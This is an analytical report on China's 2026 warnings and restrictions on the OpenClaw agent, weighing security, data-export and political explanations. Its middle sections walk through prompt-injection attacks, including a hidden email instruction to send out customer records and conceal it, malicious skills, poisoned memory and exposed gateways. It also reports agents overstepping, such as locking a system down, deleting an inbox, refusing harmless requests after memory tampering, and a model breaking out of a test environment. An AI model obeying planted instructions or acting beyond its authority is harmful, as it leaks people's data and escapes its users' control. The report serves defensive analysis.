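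Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, had by then warned against relying on updates. According to *官方频发“龙虾”风险提示,360推出OpenClaw安全部署指南*, an article on 环球网, the website of the newspaper Global Times, he said that installing the latest version fixes known flaws but does not remove the risk. The agent still makes its own decisions, uses the computer's resources and runs skills from many sources. The same article reports that the security company 360 had released its own guide to installing OpenClaw safely, adding to the official advice.

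Later warnings also covered other agents. CNCERT warned that some skills carry a risk of "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) or secret cryptocurrency mining, according to a news flash in 证券时报 (Securities Times). In July the NVDB issued a warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It alleged that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 sent information about users' region and identity to a remote server without consent, according to *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026), a news flash from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

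The NVDB called this a backdoor and told organisations to check for those versions immediately, then remove them or update to a newer release without the code. It also advised them to control which outside addresses their programming tools could contact. The OpenClaw guidelines had dealt mainly with careless owners and outside attackers, but in the Claude Code warning the NVDB suspected the product's American developer.

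The Ministry of State Security went further on 5 August, after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 千龙网's *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026), a state television report on a Beijing news site, the ministry asked the public not to use foreign AI tools of unknown origin and not to give any AI tool full permissions on a device. It told staff of Party and government bodies and research institutes never to enter classified documents, work materials or sensitive internal information into any online AI tool, with no exception for Chinese ones.

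### An office worker who follows every point

The office worker from the earlier example wants last month's electricity bill in her budget spreadsheet. Suppose she works for a private company and follows all the advice published by the end of March.

She cannot put OpenClaw on her usual computer, so the IT department approves a spare laptop on a separate part of the network. She downloads the latest version from the official site and runs it in a container, under an account without administrator rights. She can use the UCAS checklist for the exact settings. She sets the gateway to accept connections only from the laptop itself, adds a login token and replaces any old keys OpenClaw had saved in plain text. She can still text the agent from her phone, because the gateway can collect messages from the chat company over an outgoing connection.

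The first problem is that her mailbox is full of private data, which the March guide says to keep away from the agent, and attachments from outside, which the NVDB advises her to treat with suspicion. So she finds the bill herself, checks that it is genuine and copies it into a folder that the agent can open. If the budget is not sensitive, she can put the spreadsheet there too. OpenClaw then reads the amount and enters it in the right cell, though by this point she could have typed the number herself in a few seconds.

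Longer jobs survive the rules better. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for digital industries, lists typical uses of OpenClaw, and they make a fair test:

- **Research and drafting.** She keeps most of this. The agent can gather material from websites that she already trusts, and draft reports or emails from it, though she has to send the emails herself or approve each one.
- **Schedules.** The agent can remind her of a deadline. Arranging meetings usually requires a calendar with other people's names and plans in it, so she loses most of that.
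- **Customer enquiries.** These come from strangers and contain personal data. She has to give them up.
- **Figures from internal systems.** The NVDB allows necessary connections with approval and testing, but sensitive figures would still go to the model company. In practice she can use the agent for harmless numbers only.

OpenClaw appeals to users because it combines these tasks, which requires broad access. According to a notice from Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College, the agent's full range of functions requires access to passwords and keys, browser history and cookies, and every file and folder on the system. A user who follows the guidelines withholds nearly all of this. Her assistant can still write, summarise, calculate and run code in its own folder, which is useful, but a chatbot with file uploads can do much of the same work.

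She also loses some of the automation. The agent has to wait for her approval before it deletes a file or sends data, so a job she starts in the evening may still be waiting in the morning. The NVDB did not say whether passing text to the language model counts as sending data. It probably had emails and uploads in mind, but if passing text does count, she would have to approve five or six steps for one short request.

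Upkeep also takes time. Users are supposed to read the code of every skill, which few office workers can do, so most would have to ask a colleague in IT or do without the skill. They should also run the newest version, but in the summer of 2026 the developers went nearly seven weeks without a release. The next release, on 31 August, changed almost every main part of the program, including security and permissions, according to the Phoenix (凤凰网) article *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026). Users who had followed the March advice would have been wise to check all their settings again.

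If she worked in a ministry, she could do even less. A departmental budget is work material, so under State Security's August advice she could not give it to OpenClaw if the agent used an online model, whether American or Chinese. She would have to use a model on the ministry's own hardware or limit the agent to public information.

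## The security case for keeping OpenClaw off state computers

Microsoft gave companies much the same advice three weeks before the notices became public. Its security researchers wrote on 19 February 2026 that OpenClaw was "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". They advised organisations that still wanted to try it to use an isolated machine, dedicated accounts and no sensitive data. They also recommended finding out where staff were already running it.

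Microsoft sells security tools and a rival assistant, so it has some interest in that conclusion. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, reached a similar conclusion in May. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (IMDA, 2026) advises against installing the agent on primary work devices that hold sensitive data. IMDA drew on the experience of Microsoft and Tencent, among others, so the two opinions are not fully independent. Still, neither Singapore nor Microsoft had any reason to help Beijing control its officials.

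Compared with this advice, most of what Bloomberg's sources described looks ordinary. The security case for these rules depends on how the agent works, so it would be the same if a Chinese company had written the software.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, coined the phrase in June 2025, five months before the first version of OpenClaw. An agent has the lethal trifecta if it combines:

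- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry data away

An attacker who can get text in front of such an agent can try to make it fetch the private data and send it out. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. For example, an agent that reads hostile web pages but holds no private data has nothing worth stealing. The last of the three includes more than email and chat. Willison points out that a request to a website, or even a link for the user to click, can carry stolen text in its address.

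Meta turned the idea into a design rule that October. Under its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. The third property includes changing things, so the rule also covers a hijacked agent that deletes records without sending anything out.

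*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenClaw has all three properties by design. It reads outside web pages and email, it can normally open any file its owner can, and it can send messages, by default even from one chat service to another. This combination doesn't require any misconfiguration, and it is the reason people install OpenClaw.

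OpenClaw's *Security*, the current overview page of its documentation, calls the default settings conservative. That's fair as far as strangers are concerned, since the gateway on an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, and pairing codes keep out unknown senders on most chat channels. But these settings only control who can talk to the agent, so it can still read web pages and emails written by anyone.

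### What happens when a bank clerk's agent reads the wrong email

Suppose a loan clerk at a state bank has installed OpenClaw on her office computer and connected it to her work mailbox. Every morning she texts it to ask for a summary of the overnight mail. One message appears to come from a small business asking about a repayment date. It also contains hidden instructions, perhaps in white letters on a white background, for any AI system reading the message to send customer records to an outside address and leave this out of its summary.

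OpenClaw fetches the emails as text, so the hidden passage can enter the prompt with the rest. The program labels outside material as external and untrusted. It also strips out known codes that an attacker could use to make retrieved text look like the user's own words, a trick that *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes. The labels help, but they are only more text in the same prompt. Nothing forces the model to follow them, though it has learned to do so most of the time.

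Databases once had a similar weakness that was easier to fix. An attacker could type a command into a form on a website, and the database behind it would run the command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The model receives one long sequence of tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. Whether its output follows the clerk or the email depends on patterns from training. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this completely.

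Filters that look for suspicious phrases don't solve the problem either, because an attacker can always rephrase. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) judged OpenClaw's own keyword-based protections inadequate for that reason.

According to the *Prompt injection* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the best recent models resist most planted instructions, while smaller and older ones remain much easier to steer. Attackers who adapt to a defence still often get past it. A clerk who pays for her own tokens probably cares about price, so she may well have picked a weaker model. An attacker can send the same email to thousands of clerks at almost no cost and needs only one of their agents to follow its instructions.

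If the clerk's agent obeys the instruction in the email, the model returns a tool call to search her files for customer records. OpenClaw's program allows the call because the agent has permission to use that tool. The program cannot detect that the instruction came from the email, and by default it does not ask the clerk for approval. The search results go back to the model, whose next tool call sends them out, either by email or inside a web address. The model then accurately reports to the clerk that a customer has asked about a repayment date. Jin and colleagues give a similar example in the office messenger Slack, where the user gets a normal-looking to-do list while the agent forwards the conversation to someone else.

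The agent could reach far more than the one email:

- **Her mailbox.** Jin and colleagues note that even a request to answer a single message can open up the mail history, contacts and calendar.
- **Her files.** These include any shared branch folders that her account can open.
- **Websites where she is logged in.** OpenClaw uses a separate browser profile by default, but if she lets it use her everyday browser, it can act as her on every site that remembers her login. The browser tool also blocks internal network addresses by default, though an agent that can run commands may have other ways to reach them.

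The agent probably could not move money. Large banks usually protect their payment and ledger systems with separate networks and extra checks, so the loss of customer files is the more realistic risk.

The attacker gets the loan records. So does any outside company that runs the model, as it does with everything the agent reads.

The bank's security team might not notice, because the mail server would record a message sent from the clerk's own account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. Smith, in *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*, a guide for heads of security, adds that ordinary monitoring tools detect the agent's processes and connections but cannot distinguish legitimate automation from a compromise. A filter that checks outgoing mail for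 customer data might still catch the file.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special access that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. The sender of the email has no right to open the bank's loan files, but the clerk does, and her agent uses her access on the sender's behalf. One proposed safeguard, which David C takes from an online discussion involving Willison, is that a model reading someone's message should have no more access than that person has. At the bank, an agent reading a stranger's email would then be safe because it couldn't open any loan files, but it also couldn't look up the repayment date.

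### Skills, open gateways, stored keys and altered memory

Instead of relying on a hidden passage, an attacker can publish a malicious skill. Microsoft describes a plausible sequence in which the skill appears on ClawHub, perhaps disguised as a useful tool, and is installed by the clerk or, if its settings allow, by the agent. The skill then collects login tokens from OpenClaw's files and changes the agent's tasks or schedule. The attacker can use the tokens to access the clerk's accounts through their normal interfaces, which looks much like routine automation.

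A malicious skill does not need program code. Its written instructions enter the prompt, so they can redirect the agent much as the hidden email did, except that the owner has chosen to trust them. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, demonstrated this with a planted skill that silently replaced a legitimate one. A harmless request then produced the output that the attacker had chosen.

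If the gateway is exposed, an attacker doesn't have to trick the model. Anyone who can reach the gateway and has its shared password or token can give the agent orders as its owner, and the documentation describes this access as effectively all-or-nothing. If the owner has turned off the login, reaching the gateway is enough. People open the gateway to other machines to use the agent remotely. OpenClaw's ready-made container images also start with a more open network setting, which the developers tell users to combine with a login. In March, CNCERT recommended both a container and a login. Under the current defaults, a user who adopted the container without the login could end up more exposed than before.

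Even a closed gateway may have flaws. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over an agent running on the visitor's own computer.

Stored keys are a separate problem. OpenClaw keeps chat logins, keys for the model company and records of past conversations in its own folder, much of it in plain text. The records can include passwords that someone pasted into a chat. A thief who copies this folder, using a skill or ordinary malware, can use the logins and keys without the agent. Uninstalling OpenClaw does not cancel stolen keys, so someone has to revoke them at each service. The reported instruction to declare past installations for a security check is therefore quite sensible.

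An attack stored in the agent's memory can continue after the clerk deletes the email, because OpenClaw reloads its memory files. Deng and colleagues planted an invented rule in an agent's memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. IMDA describes a slower attack that uses two notes. One is an instruction to gather financial data in one place when preparing a report, and the other is an instruction to back up such collections externally. Each looks like reasonable office practice, so a person checking the memory file might leave both. When the agent next prepares a financial report, it follows both instructions and sends the data out.

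### Damage without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Li, Li and Li (2026) call this "harmful misoperation" in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*. The agent has to guess what a vague request means, then acts with its owner's permissions. If it misunderstands a request to clear out old drafts, it may delete the wrong folder, whereas a chatbot would only give a useless answer.

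Deng and colleagues gave OpenClaw a basic request to check a system's security. Each step it took seemed justifiable on its own, but the agent changed the firewall and shut down services until nobody could reach the system.

Telling the agent to ask before acting is not a dependable precaution. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw condenses the older parts of a long conversation, and instructions can get lost. Jin and colleagues describe a case in which the agent lost its safety instructions this way and then deleted a user's whole inbox. An approval step built into the software would not be lost in condensing, but the owner has to turn it on.

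Meta says its Rule of Two does not protect against agents' mistakes. Even a bank that blocked every attacker would therefore have a reason not to give OpenClaw access to its only copy of a customer's file.

### Why an office is worse than a home

People who run OpenClaw at home mostly risk their own data. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer said it was good that hobbyists were trying the software first, because others could learn from them before companies used it. A clerk's loan files, however, belong to customers who never agreed to that risk, and one mistake could expose hundreds of them.

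Office work also makes the Rule of Two hard to satisfy. A home user can keep the agent away from her email and still have fun with it. A bank has to read mail from strangers, keep private records and send replies. Under Meta's rule, the clerk would have to give up one of the three properties:

- The agent could read mail only from senders she trusts, but then it could not help with most customers.
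- It could run without access to the bank's records, but then it could summarise a customer's question and not look up the answer.
- It could read everything and draft replies, with the clerk approving each message or change. This is workable if she really reads what she approves. Meta warns that people sometimes confirm without looking.

A compromised agent is more dangerous on an office network because an attacker can use it to look for other machines. OpenClaw makes that search a little easier. Its gateway announces itself on the local network so that the owner's other devices can find it, and in an office a colleague's infected computer could pick up the announcement too. In its most detailed setting, the announcement reveals the owner's username and whether the machine offers remote login.

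A shared agent is a security risk even without malware, because everyone who may message it can use the same permissions. If the clerk adds her agent to the branch's group chat, a junior colleague could ask it for a file he has no right to open. Jin and colleagues imagine a milder case in a university laboratory, where one student tells the agent about a medical appointment and another later asks who is free on Friday. The second student might learn about the appointment although nobody meant to share it.

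Some staff install OpenClaw without telling anyone, so nobody else knows to update it, check its skills or revoke its keys. Microsoft published searches that security teams can run to find OpenClaw on company machines, including under its two earlier names. Such searches make a ban much easier for a large bank to check than a rule about settings, which would require someone to inspect the network access, permissions and skills of every permitted copy, and do it again after each update.

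The banks also lost little from the restriction at the time. OpenClaw was under four months old in early March, so essential banking work very likely did not depend on it yet.

This reasoning applies to office computers and phones on the office network. It is a weak justification for the reported ban on use by military families, because a spouse's home computer should not hold military records.

### Flaws in other office software

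Singling out OpenClaw can look unfair, because ministries and banks also run Windows, web browsers and email programs, all of which regularly have serious flaws. AI assistants from large companies have also had the same weakness as OpenClaw. Willison's list of products that researchers had attacked through planted instructions includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT.

Willison found that the companies had promptly fixed almost all of these cases, usually by closing the route through which the data left. A company that controls a whole product can do this for all its customers. But OpenClaw's users combine a model, tools and skills from different sources, so no single company can close every route between them.

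OpenClaw's developers also usually take no action on a report that shows only prompt injection, unless the attack gets past another barrier such as the login or the sandbox. This policy is defensible because they assume that someone can manipulate the model, and they tell users to limit what it can reach. But the bank must set those limits itself, and an update will not remove the underlying weakness as it would a normal Windows bug.

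The objection has some force. Many of OpenClaw's flaws are normal bugs that updates can fix, and those alone would not justify treating it differently from a browser. The trifecta argument also applies to every agent with the same three properties, whoever sells it. A ministry that banned OpenClaw but let staff run a similar Chinese agent with the same access would need another reason for the distinction.

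### Whether a ban drives use underground

Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security company Zafran, admitted to Goldman that there was little chance of suppressing users' curiosity about OpenClaw. A bank clerk who cannot run it at work might send documents to her personal account and process them with the agent at home. The bank would then have no logs and no way to disconnect the machine, which is worse than a supervised installation in the office.

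How often this happened is unknown. A ban might well make it more common, but the order to declare existing copies suggests that unapproved use began before the notices. Most clerks also probably would not risk their jobs to save an hour of typing, because sending customer records to a private account would be a serious breach at almost any bank, whatever its policy on AI.

The notices that allowed use with approval deal with this problem better than the outright bans. An employee with a good reason to try OpenClaw can ask, and the IT department can give her a machine with no customer data on it. This is roughly what the security company Sophos would accept. Its *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* describes the agent as a research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. A flat ban still seems reasonable for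 a clerk with access to thousands of loan files, but it makes less sense for the bank's programmers, who have more legitimate reasons to test agents and know how to hide one. The order to declare earlier installations will uncover few of them if managers punish the employees who comply.

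## The case that data and political control drove the restrictions

The best reason to doubt that software flaws alone explain the notices is that even a bug-free version of OpenClaw would need to send office documents to whichever company runs the language model. Patching the gateway would not change that, and a Chinese ministry cares a great deal about which company receives its documents.

China had restricted foreign products at state workplaces before, and software bugs were not the obvious reason. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2021 that the government was limiting the use of Tesla cars by military staff and employees of some state companies because of the data the cars collect. In September 2023 it reported that central agencies had told officials not to use iPhones for work or bring them to the office, though few people considered the iPhone unusually insecure. As with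 OpenClaw, anonymous sources described unpublished orders that did not affect ordinary buyers.

### Where the office data goes

Suppose the loan clerk at the state bank wants her agent to use Claude. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users in mainland China. Instead of opening an account, she would probably buy access from a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to foreign models.

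The magazine China Newsweek reports in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) ("is this easy-money business going cold?") that many relay operators register or buy a pool of foreign accounts, rent a server abroad and resell access well below the official price. One operator put the start-up cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan. The clerk's prompt, with the customer's loan file in it, goes to the relay's server and then to the American company, and the answer comes back the same way. The relay keeps a copy of the traffic in both directions, according to 脑极体 (2026) in *AI中转站的生死一梦*, a column on the business site 钛媒体. Two outsiders then have the file: the American company and the relay operator, who may be a stranger renting a server. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer, told China Newsweek that some operators sell complete conversations to model developers as training data.

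American courts can order an American model company to hand over data it stores, in many cases even when the server is in another country. Chinese officials could object to that even if they didn't suspect Anthropic of spying. A single prompt rarely reveals much, but thousands of prompts from banks and ministries would reveal what the state is working on and who is doing it. An agent also sends more data than a chatbot does, because it opens files by itself and the user doesn't choose each passage it sends.

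Concern about control of data may explain the reported ban on military families using OpenClaw better than the security case does, though this is a guess. A spouse's computer holds no office records, but the calendar and messages on it could show when a unit is about to move. Similarly, in 2018 a public map of seemingly harmless data from the fitness app Strava revealed foreign soldiers' running routes around their bases.

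### The rules on important data and transfers abroad

No one may send state secrets to an online model. The rules for "important data" are less strict. The State Council's regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, define important data as data in certain fields, groups or regions, or above a certain precision or scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if someone leaked, altered or misused it. A bank's full record of loans to arms manufacturers might meet that definition, but a customer's question about a repayment date does not.

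The definition is loose, so regulators draw up lists for their own fields. Since March 2024 a company has not had to treat data as important when sending it abroad unless an authority has notified it or published a list that covers the data. Personal information has separate thresholds, which count the people affected since 1 January of the same year:

| Data leaving China | Operator of critical information infrastructure | Other companies |
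|---|---|---|
| Important data | Security assessment by the CAC | Security assessment by the CAC |
| Sensitive personal information, such as financial account details | Security assessment | Assessment above 10,000 people; below that, a standard contract or certification |
| Other personal information | Security assessment | Assessment above 1 million people; contract or certification from 100,000; neither below that |

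The exemptions cover activities such as cross-border payments and hotel bookings, but not summarising email. Because a loan file usually includes account details, even a small bank would need at least a standard contract with the foreign recipient, and Anthropic does not accept the bank as a customer. In Shao's view, foreign models currently have no fully compliant route into mainland China, however a reseller packages them. Under the Data Security Law, a company that illegally exports important data can be fined up to 10 million yuan.

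All this is a good reason to keep a foreign model away from bank records, but a weaker reason to keep OpenClaw off the computer, because the clerk could connect the agent to a Chinese model and the file would stay in the country. A rule aimed at data exports could have allowed OpenClaw with domestic models only. Neither Bloomberg's sources nor Reuters' mentioned such an exemption.

A broader worry about secrecy fits the notices better. When the Ministry of State Security told officials in August to keep work materials out of online AI tools, it made no exception for Chinese tools. On that view, sending text outside the office is harmful whichever country it goes to.

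### Xi's holistic approach to national security

Xi Jinping introduced his "holistic approach to national security" in April 2014. It originally covered eleven fields, including the economy, culture, society and information, and officials have since added others, including data and AI. Political security, meaning the rule of the Communist Party and the socialist system, is the foundation for the rest. Under the Data Security Law, this approach is the basis for protecting data.

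In its report on the notices, Bloomberg called data a core pillar of the doctrine. The text in ThePrint mentions Beijing's earlier warnings that foreign actors were seeking geospatial and genetic datasets. Such data can matter to national security even without a hack, and officials could easily think the same of a bank's loan records.

The doctrine also makes it harder to distinguish a security measure from political control. Bloomberg's sources said the notices gave security as the reason. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so an official could use it for a badly configured gateway, a leak to an American company or a threat to the Party.

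The doctrine covers food, culture and the deep sea, so it would fit almost any order about OpenClaw, including one to adopt the agent under supervision. The doctrine makes a political motive plausible, but it can't show that anyone had one in March 2026.

### The campaign against the internet companies

Bloomberg suggested, without citing anyone, that Beijing was also worried about losing control of a potentially ground-breaking technology. It compared this to the Party's campaign against Alibaba and other internet companies, which the government came to see as a threat because they had gathered so much data and become so much a part of daily life.

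The campaign began in November 2020, when regulators stopped the listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was to start. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April for abusing its market position. The case of the ride-hailing company Didi is closer to the present dispute. The CAC opened a review of Didi in July 2021, days after it listed in New York, and had its app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan. The CAC said Didi's handling of data had seriously affected national security, and kept the details secret on national security grounds.

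The Didi case shows that Beijing will hurt a successful Chinese company over data with little explanation. Otherwise, it is a poor comparison for OpenClaw. Alibaba and Didi had owners, headquarters and central databases, while OpenClaw is free code that runs on its users' own machines and rented servers. The nearest equivalents to Alibaba and Didi were Tencent and the other companies distributing OpenClaw. If Beijing had mainly worried about losing control, those companies would have been the obvious targets, yet people were queuing for installations at Baidu on the day of Bloomberg's report.

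One could reply that free code is more worrying because the CAC has no company to summon. Chinese companies that offer chatbots to the public must register them and keep the output within political limits, but an agent connected to Claude avoids these requirements. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes such requirements as increasingly part of AI systems' design.

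But the registration rules apply to services for the public and don't cover a tool that an office runs for itself. The CAC's summer campaign against misuse of AI also focused on other problems. It removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with about 49,000 accounts, according to the CAC's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The published examples include fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, vulgar remakes of classic novels and sexual content in chatbots, and none concerns a foreign model or an agent on an office computer.

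### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that the start-up Butterfly Effect released in March 2025. Its founders and most of its engineers were Chinese, but it used American models and served customers abroad. The company moved its headquarters and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced it would buy Manus, reportedly for $2 billion to $3 billion. China's commerce ministry began an investigation in January 2026. By late March, American newspapers were reporting that China had barred Manus executives from leaving the country, and on 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission blocked the sale. Meta cut its ties in June, and Manus announced in August it would operate independently.

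This was a severe state order. The consultancy China Policy, in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, read it as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive. The investigation was already under way when the notices went out, so some part of the government was already concerned about agents for reasons beyond software bugs.

The worry in that case, though, was about Chinese technology going to an American buyer, whereas the notices kept foreign-made software out of Chinese offices. The commerce ministry's later talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai also concerned technology leaving China. They covered limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to a Reuters report summarised in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Beijing has no such technology to protect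 in OpenClaw, because anyone can already copy it.

The Manus case also suggests that Beijing has no general fear of agents. Just over two weeks after the veto, the CAC and two other central bodies published their opinions promoting agents. According to China Policy's summary of his comments, the lawyer Wang Xinrui says the document is meant partly for state-owned enterprises and public institutions, and gives them rules for pilots and wider use. The opinions reserve final decisions for the user and forbid agents to go beyond what the user has authorised. Beijing seems to want agents in state enterprises, provided someone there can control them.

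### Claude Code

The NVDB's July 2026 alert about Claude Code is better evidence on data, because it dealt openly with information going to an American company. According to 陈 (2026), in *工信部首次定调：Claude Code危害严重*, users had found that the tool read the computer's time zone and checked whether its connection went through an address containing the name of a Chinese cloud provider, AI company or relay. If it found a match, it changed characters in the date in the hidden instructions sent with each request. Anthropic could recognise the change without the user noticing it.

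A member of the Claude Code team confirmed this on 1 July, a day after a Reddit user exposed it. He described it as an experiment, begun in March, to counter unauthorised resellers and distillation (training a model on another model's output). He said the company had already planned to remove the code.

The NVDB had a fair complaint, since it is hard to defend a program that secretly marks users for apparent links to one country. "Backdoor" is a stretch, because the word usually means a hidden way into a system, and this code sent a signal out. MLex's *China cybersecurity unit warns against Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) places the alert within wider efforts to tighten control over strategic AI. But the NVDB let users update to a clean version instead of removing the tool. An agency trying to drive out foreign AI would be unlikely to offer that choice, especially for a product that sends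 source code to an American company whenever someone uses it.

Alibaba's ban was stricter, and it was a company decision. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) cites an insider who confirmed that employees could no longer use Anthropic's tools from 10 July. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that a source also told Reuters about the ban. Both articles appeared on 3 July, five days before the NVDB's alert, and neither mentions a government instruction.

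Alibaba had its own reasons for its reported ban on Claude Code. Anthropic had accused the company of distillation, and Alibaba sells a competing tool, Qoder, which it recommended to staff. Guo Tao, an AI expert quoted in Yicai Global's *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*, said the company had previously encouraged programmers to use both foreign and Chinese tools, but changed its mind because it feared that its research data could leak or that Anthropic could trace it. The switch also looked good for business, as Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 12 per cent on the day of the NVDB's alert, according to 虎嗅网's *Claude Code安全漏洞加速国产AI编程工具替代进程，阿里Qoder等受益* (2026).

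Since September 2025, Anthropic had barred businesses under majority Chinese ownership, including those based abroad, from its services. A lawyer quoted by RTÉ called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. The ban did not work very well. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) reports that the writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026 and found none using Chinese coding tools, though she acknowledged some bias in whom she met. By July, Ant Group and ByteDance had reportedly reached Claude through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

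For months after the notices, large private companies in China apparently kept using a foreign agent that Beijing could have told them to drop, while an American company worked harder than any other to stop them.

### Action against resellers

On 8 June the Ministry of State Security published a warning about AI relays, which 央视新闻's *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026) reproduces. The ministry said that some relays sent users' data to foreign servers without the security assessment required by law, and that this could expose trade secrets or even state secrets. This is the clearest official version of the data-transfer argument, though it came three months after the notices and was not about OpenClaw. The ministry advised people to choose authorised relays, remove sensitive details before using them and report anyone using a relay to steal state secrets, but it did not tell the public to stop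 using relays.

The police went further in at least one case, according to a Shanghai relay operator who calls himself Guapi. He wrote in May that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and that he was out on bail and expected a conviction. China Newsweek reported his account.

Shao explained that bypassing a foreign platform's login checks and location limits may count in China as breaking into a computer system, or as supplying tools for it. She thought an operator with more than 10,000 users and a monthly turnover of 500,000 yuan could face three to seven years in prison. If the police used that law against Guapi, they were in effect protecting an American company's access controls. Another operator told the magazine that relays were not illegal in themselves, but that many used illegal methods, such as mass-registering accounts or paying with stolen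 credit cards.

People in the trade estimate that 60 to 70 per cent of the grey-market relays that could be found online disappeared within three months of May, according to 脑极体. There are no official figures, and some of those relays closed because foreign companies had blocked their accounts. Others still operate fairly openly. An occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other foreign models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) wants Washington to act against the same resellers, so hostility to relays is not unique to China.

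### The evidence of motive

The only direct evidence of why the notices went out comes from Bloomberg's sources, who said the notices cited security. No official, named or anonymous, has told Bloomberg or Reuters that foreign data transfers or political control were the reason. The rest of the case is inference from doctrine, older campaigns and what other agencies did months later.

Bloomberg acknowledged that government warnings had focused mostly on the technology. Two days before its report, the People's Daily published a long interview with an expert from an institution under the technology ministry, who discussed the dangers of agents in fields from finance to energy. The NVDB's twelve points did not include advice to choose a Chinese model, though that omission alone proves little because the database's subject is vulnerabilities. But in June the Ministry of State Security openly warned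 about data going abroad, and in August it warned about foreign AI tools. Chinese officials are evidently willing to raise such concerns in public, so their near-silence in March is some evidence against data and political control as the motive.

Other governments have also restricted foreign AI. Australia ordered its government bodies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their devices in February 2025, a few days after Taiwan told its agencies not to use them. Defenders of the Chinese notices can fairly cite these as ordinary precautions. The comparison also supports the data argument, because much of the objection to DeepSeek concerned where the data went and which government could demand it, and a state doesn't have to be authoritarian to worry about that. But the comparison undermines the idea that a restriction on office devices reveals a wish for political control.

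Concern about data leaving the office probably played some part, especially at banks and in the military, where it would be strange if nobody had raised it. Fear of losing control over the technology is a much more speculative explanation, since private use continued and central bodies were soon promoting agents. The text of a single notice could change this assessment. If it allowed OpenClaw with a model running on the agency's own hardware, data was probably the main concern. If it banned the agent even then, the main concern was more likely what the software could do to the computer.

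## The case for adoption made by local governments and companies

On 7 March 2026, four days before Bloomberg's report on the notices, the government of Longgang, an industrial district of Shenzhen, proposed subsidies for companies that used OpenClaw. The high-tech zone in Wuxi, a manufacturing city west of Shanghai, followed on 9 March, and at least five other cities and districts had done so by 11 March. Most of these proposals were consultation drafts, which are not binding until a government adopts a final version.

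Promoters argue that an AI agent lets one person do work that used to take a team, so people with skills but little money can start companies. Factories that use agents well should also produce more with the same staff. Every agent needs a language model and computing power, which Chinese companies can sell. Because OpenClaw was new, a district that attracted its developers early might keep the companies they built. Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) describes Shenzhen, Shanghai and Wuxi competing for developers and start-ups on this basis.

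Supporters of adoption argue that the security case for keeping OpenClaw off state computers leaves out the harm to small companies. State agencies and state-owned enterprises are among the biggest customers in China. If they refuse a new kind of software, the small companies that build on it lose their best chance of a large contract.

### Longgang's ten points

The Longgang District government's draft is titled *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）* ("measures to support the development of OpenClaw and OPCs"). An OPC, or one-person company, is a business that a single founder runs with AI tools. The measures would last three years, but the draft leaves the starting date blank.

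| Subject | Support | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Installation and development | Subsidies for platforms that install OpenClaw free in "lobster service zones"; awards for important code, skills for local industries and uses with robots | 2 million yuan for the awards |
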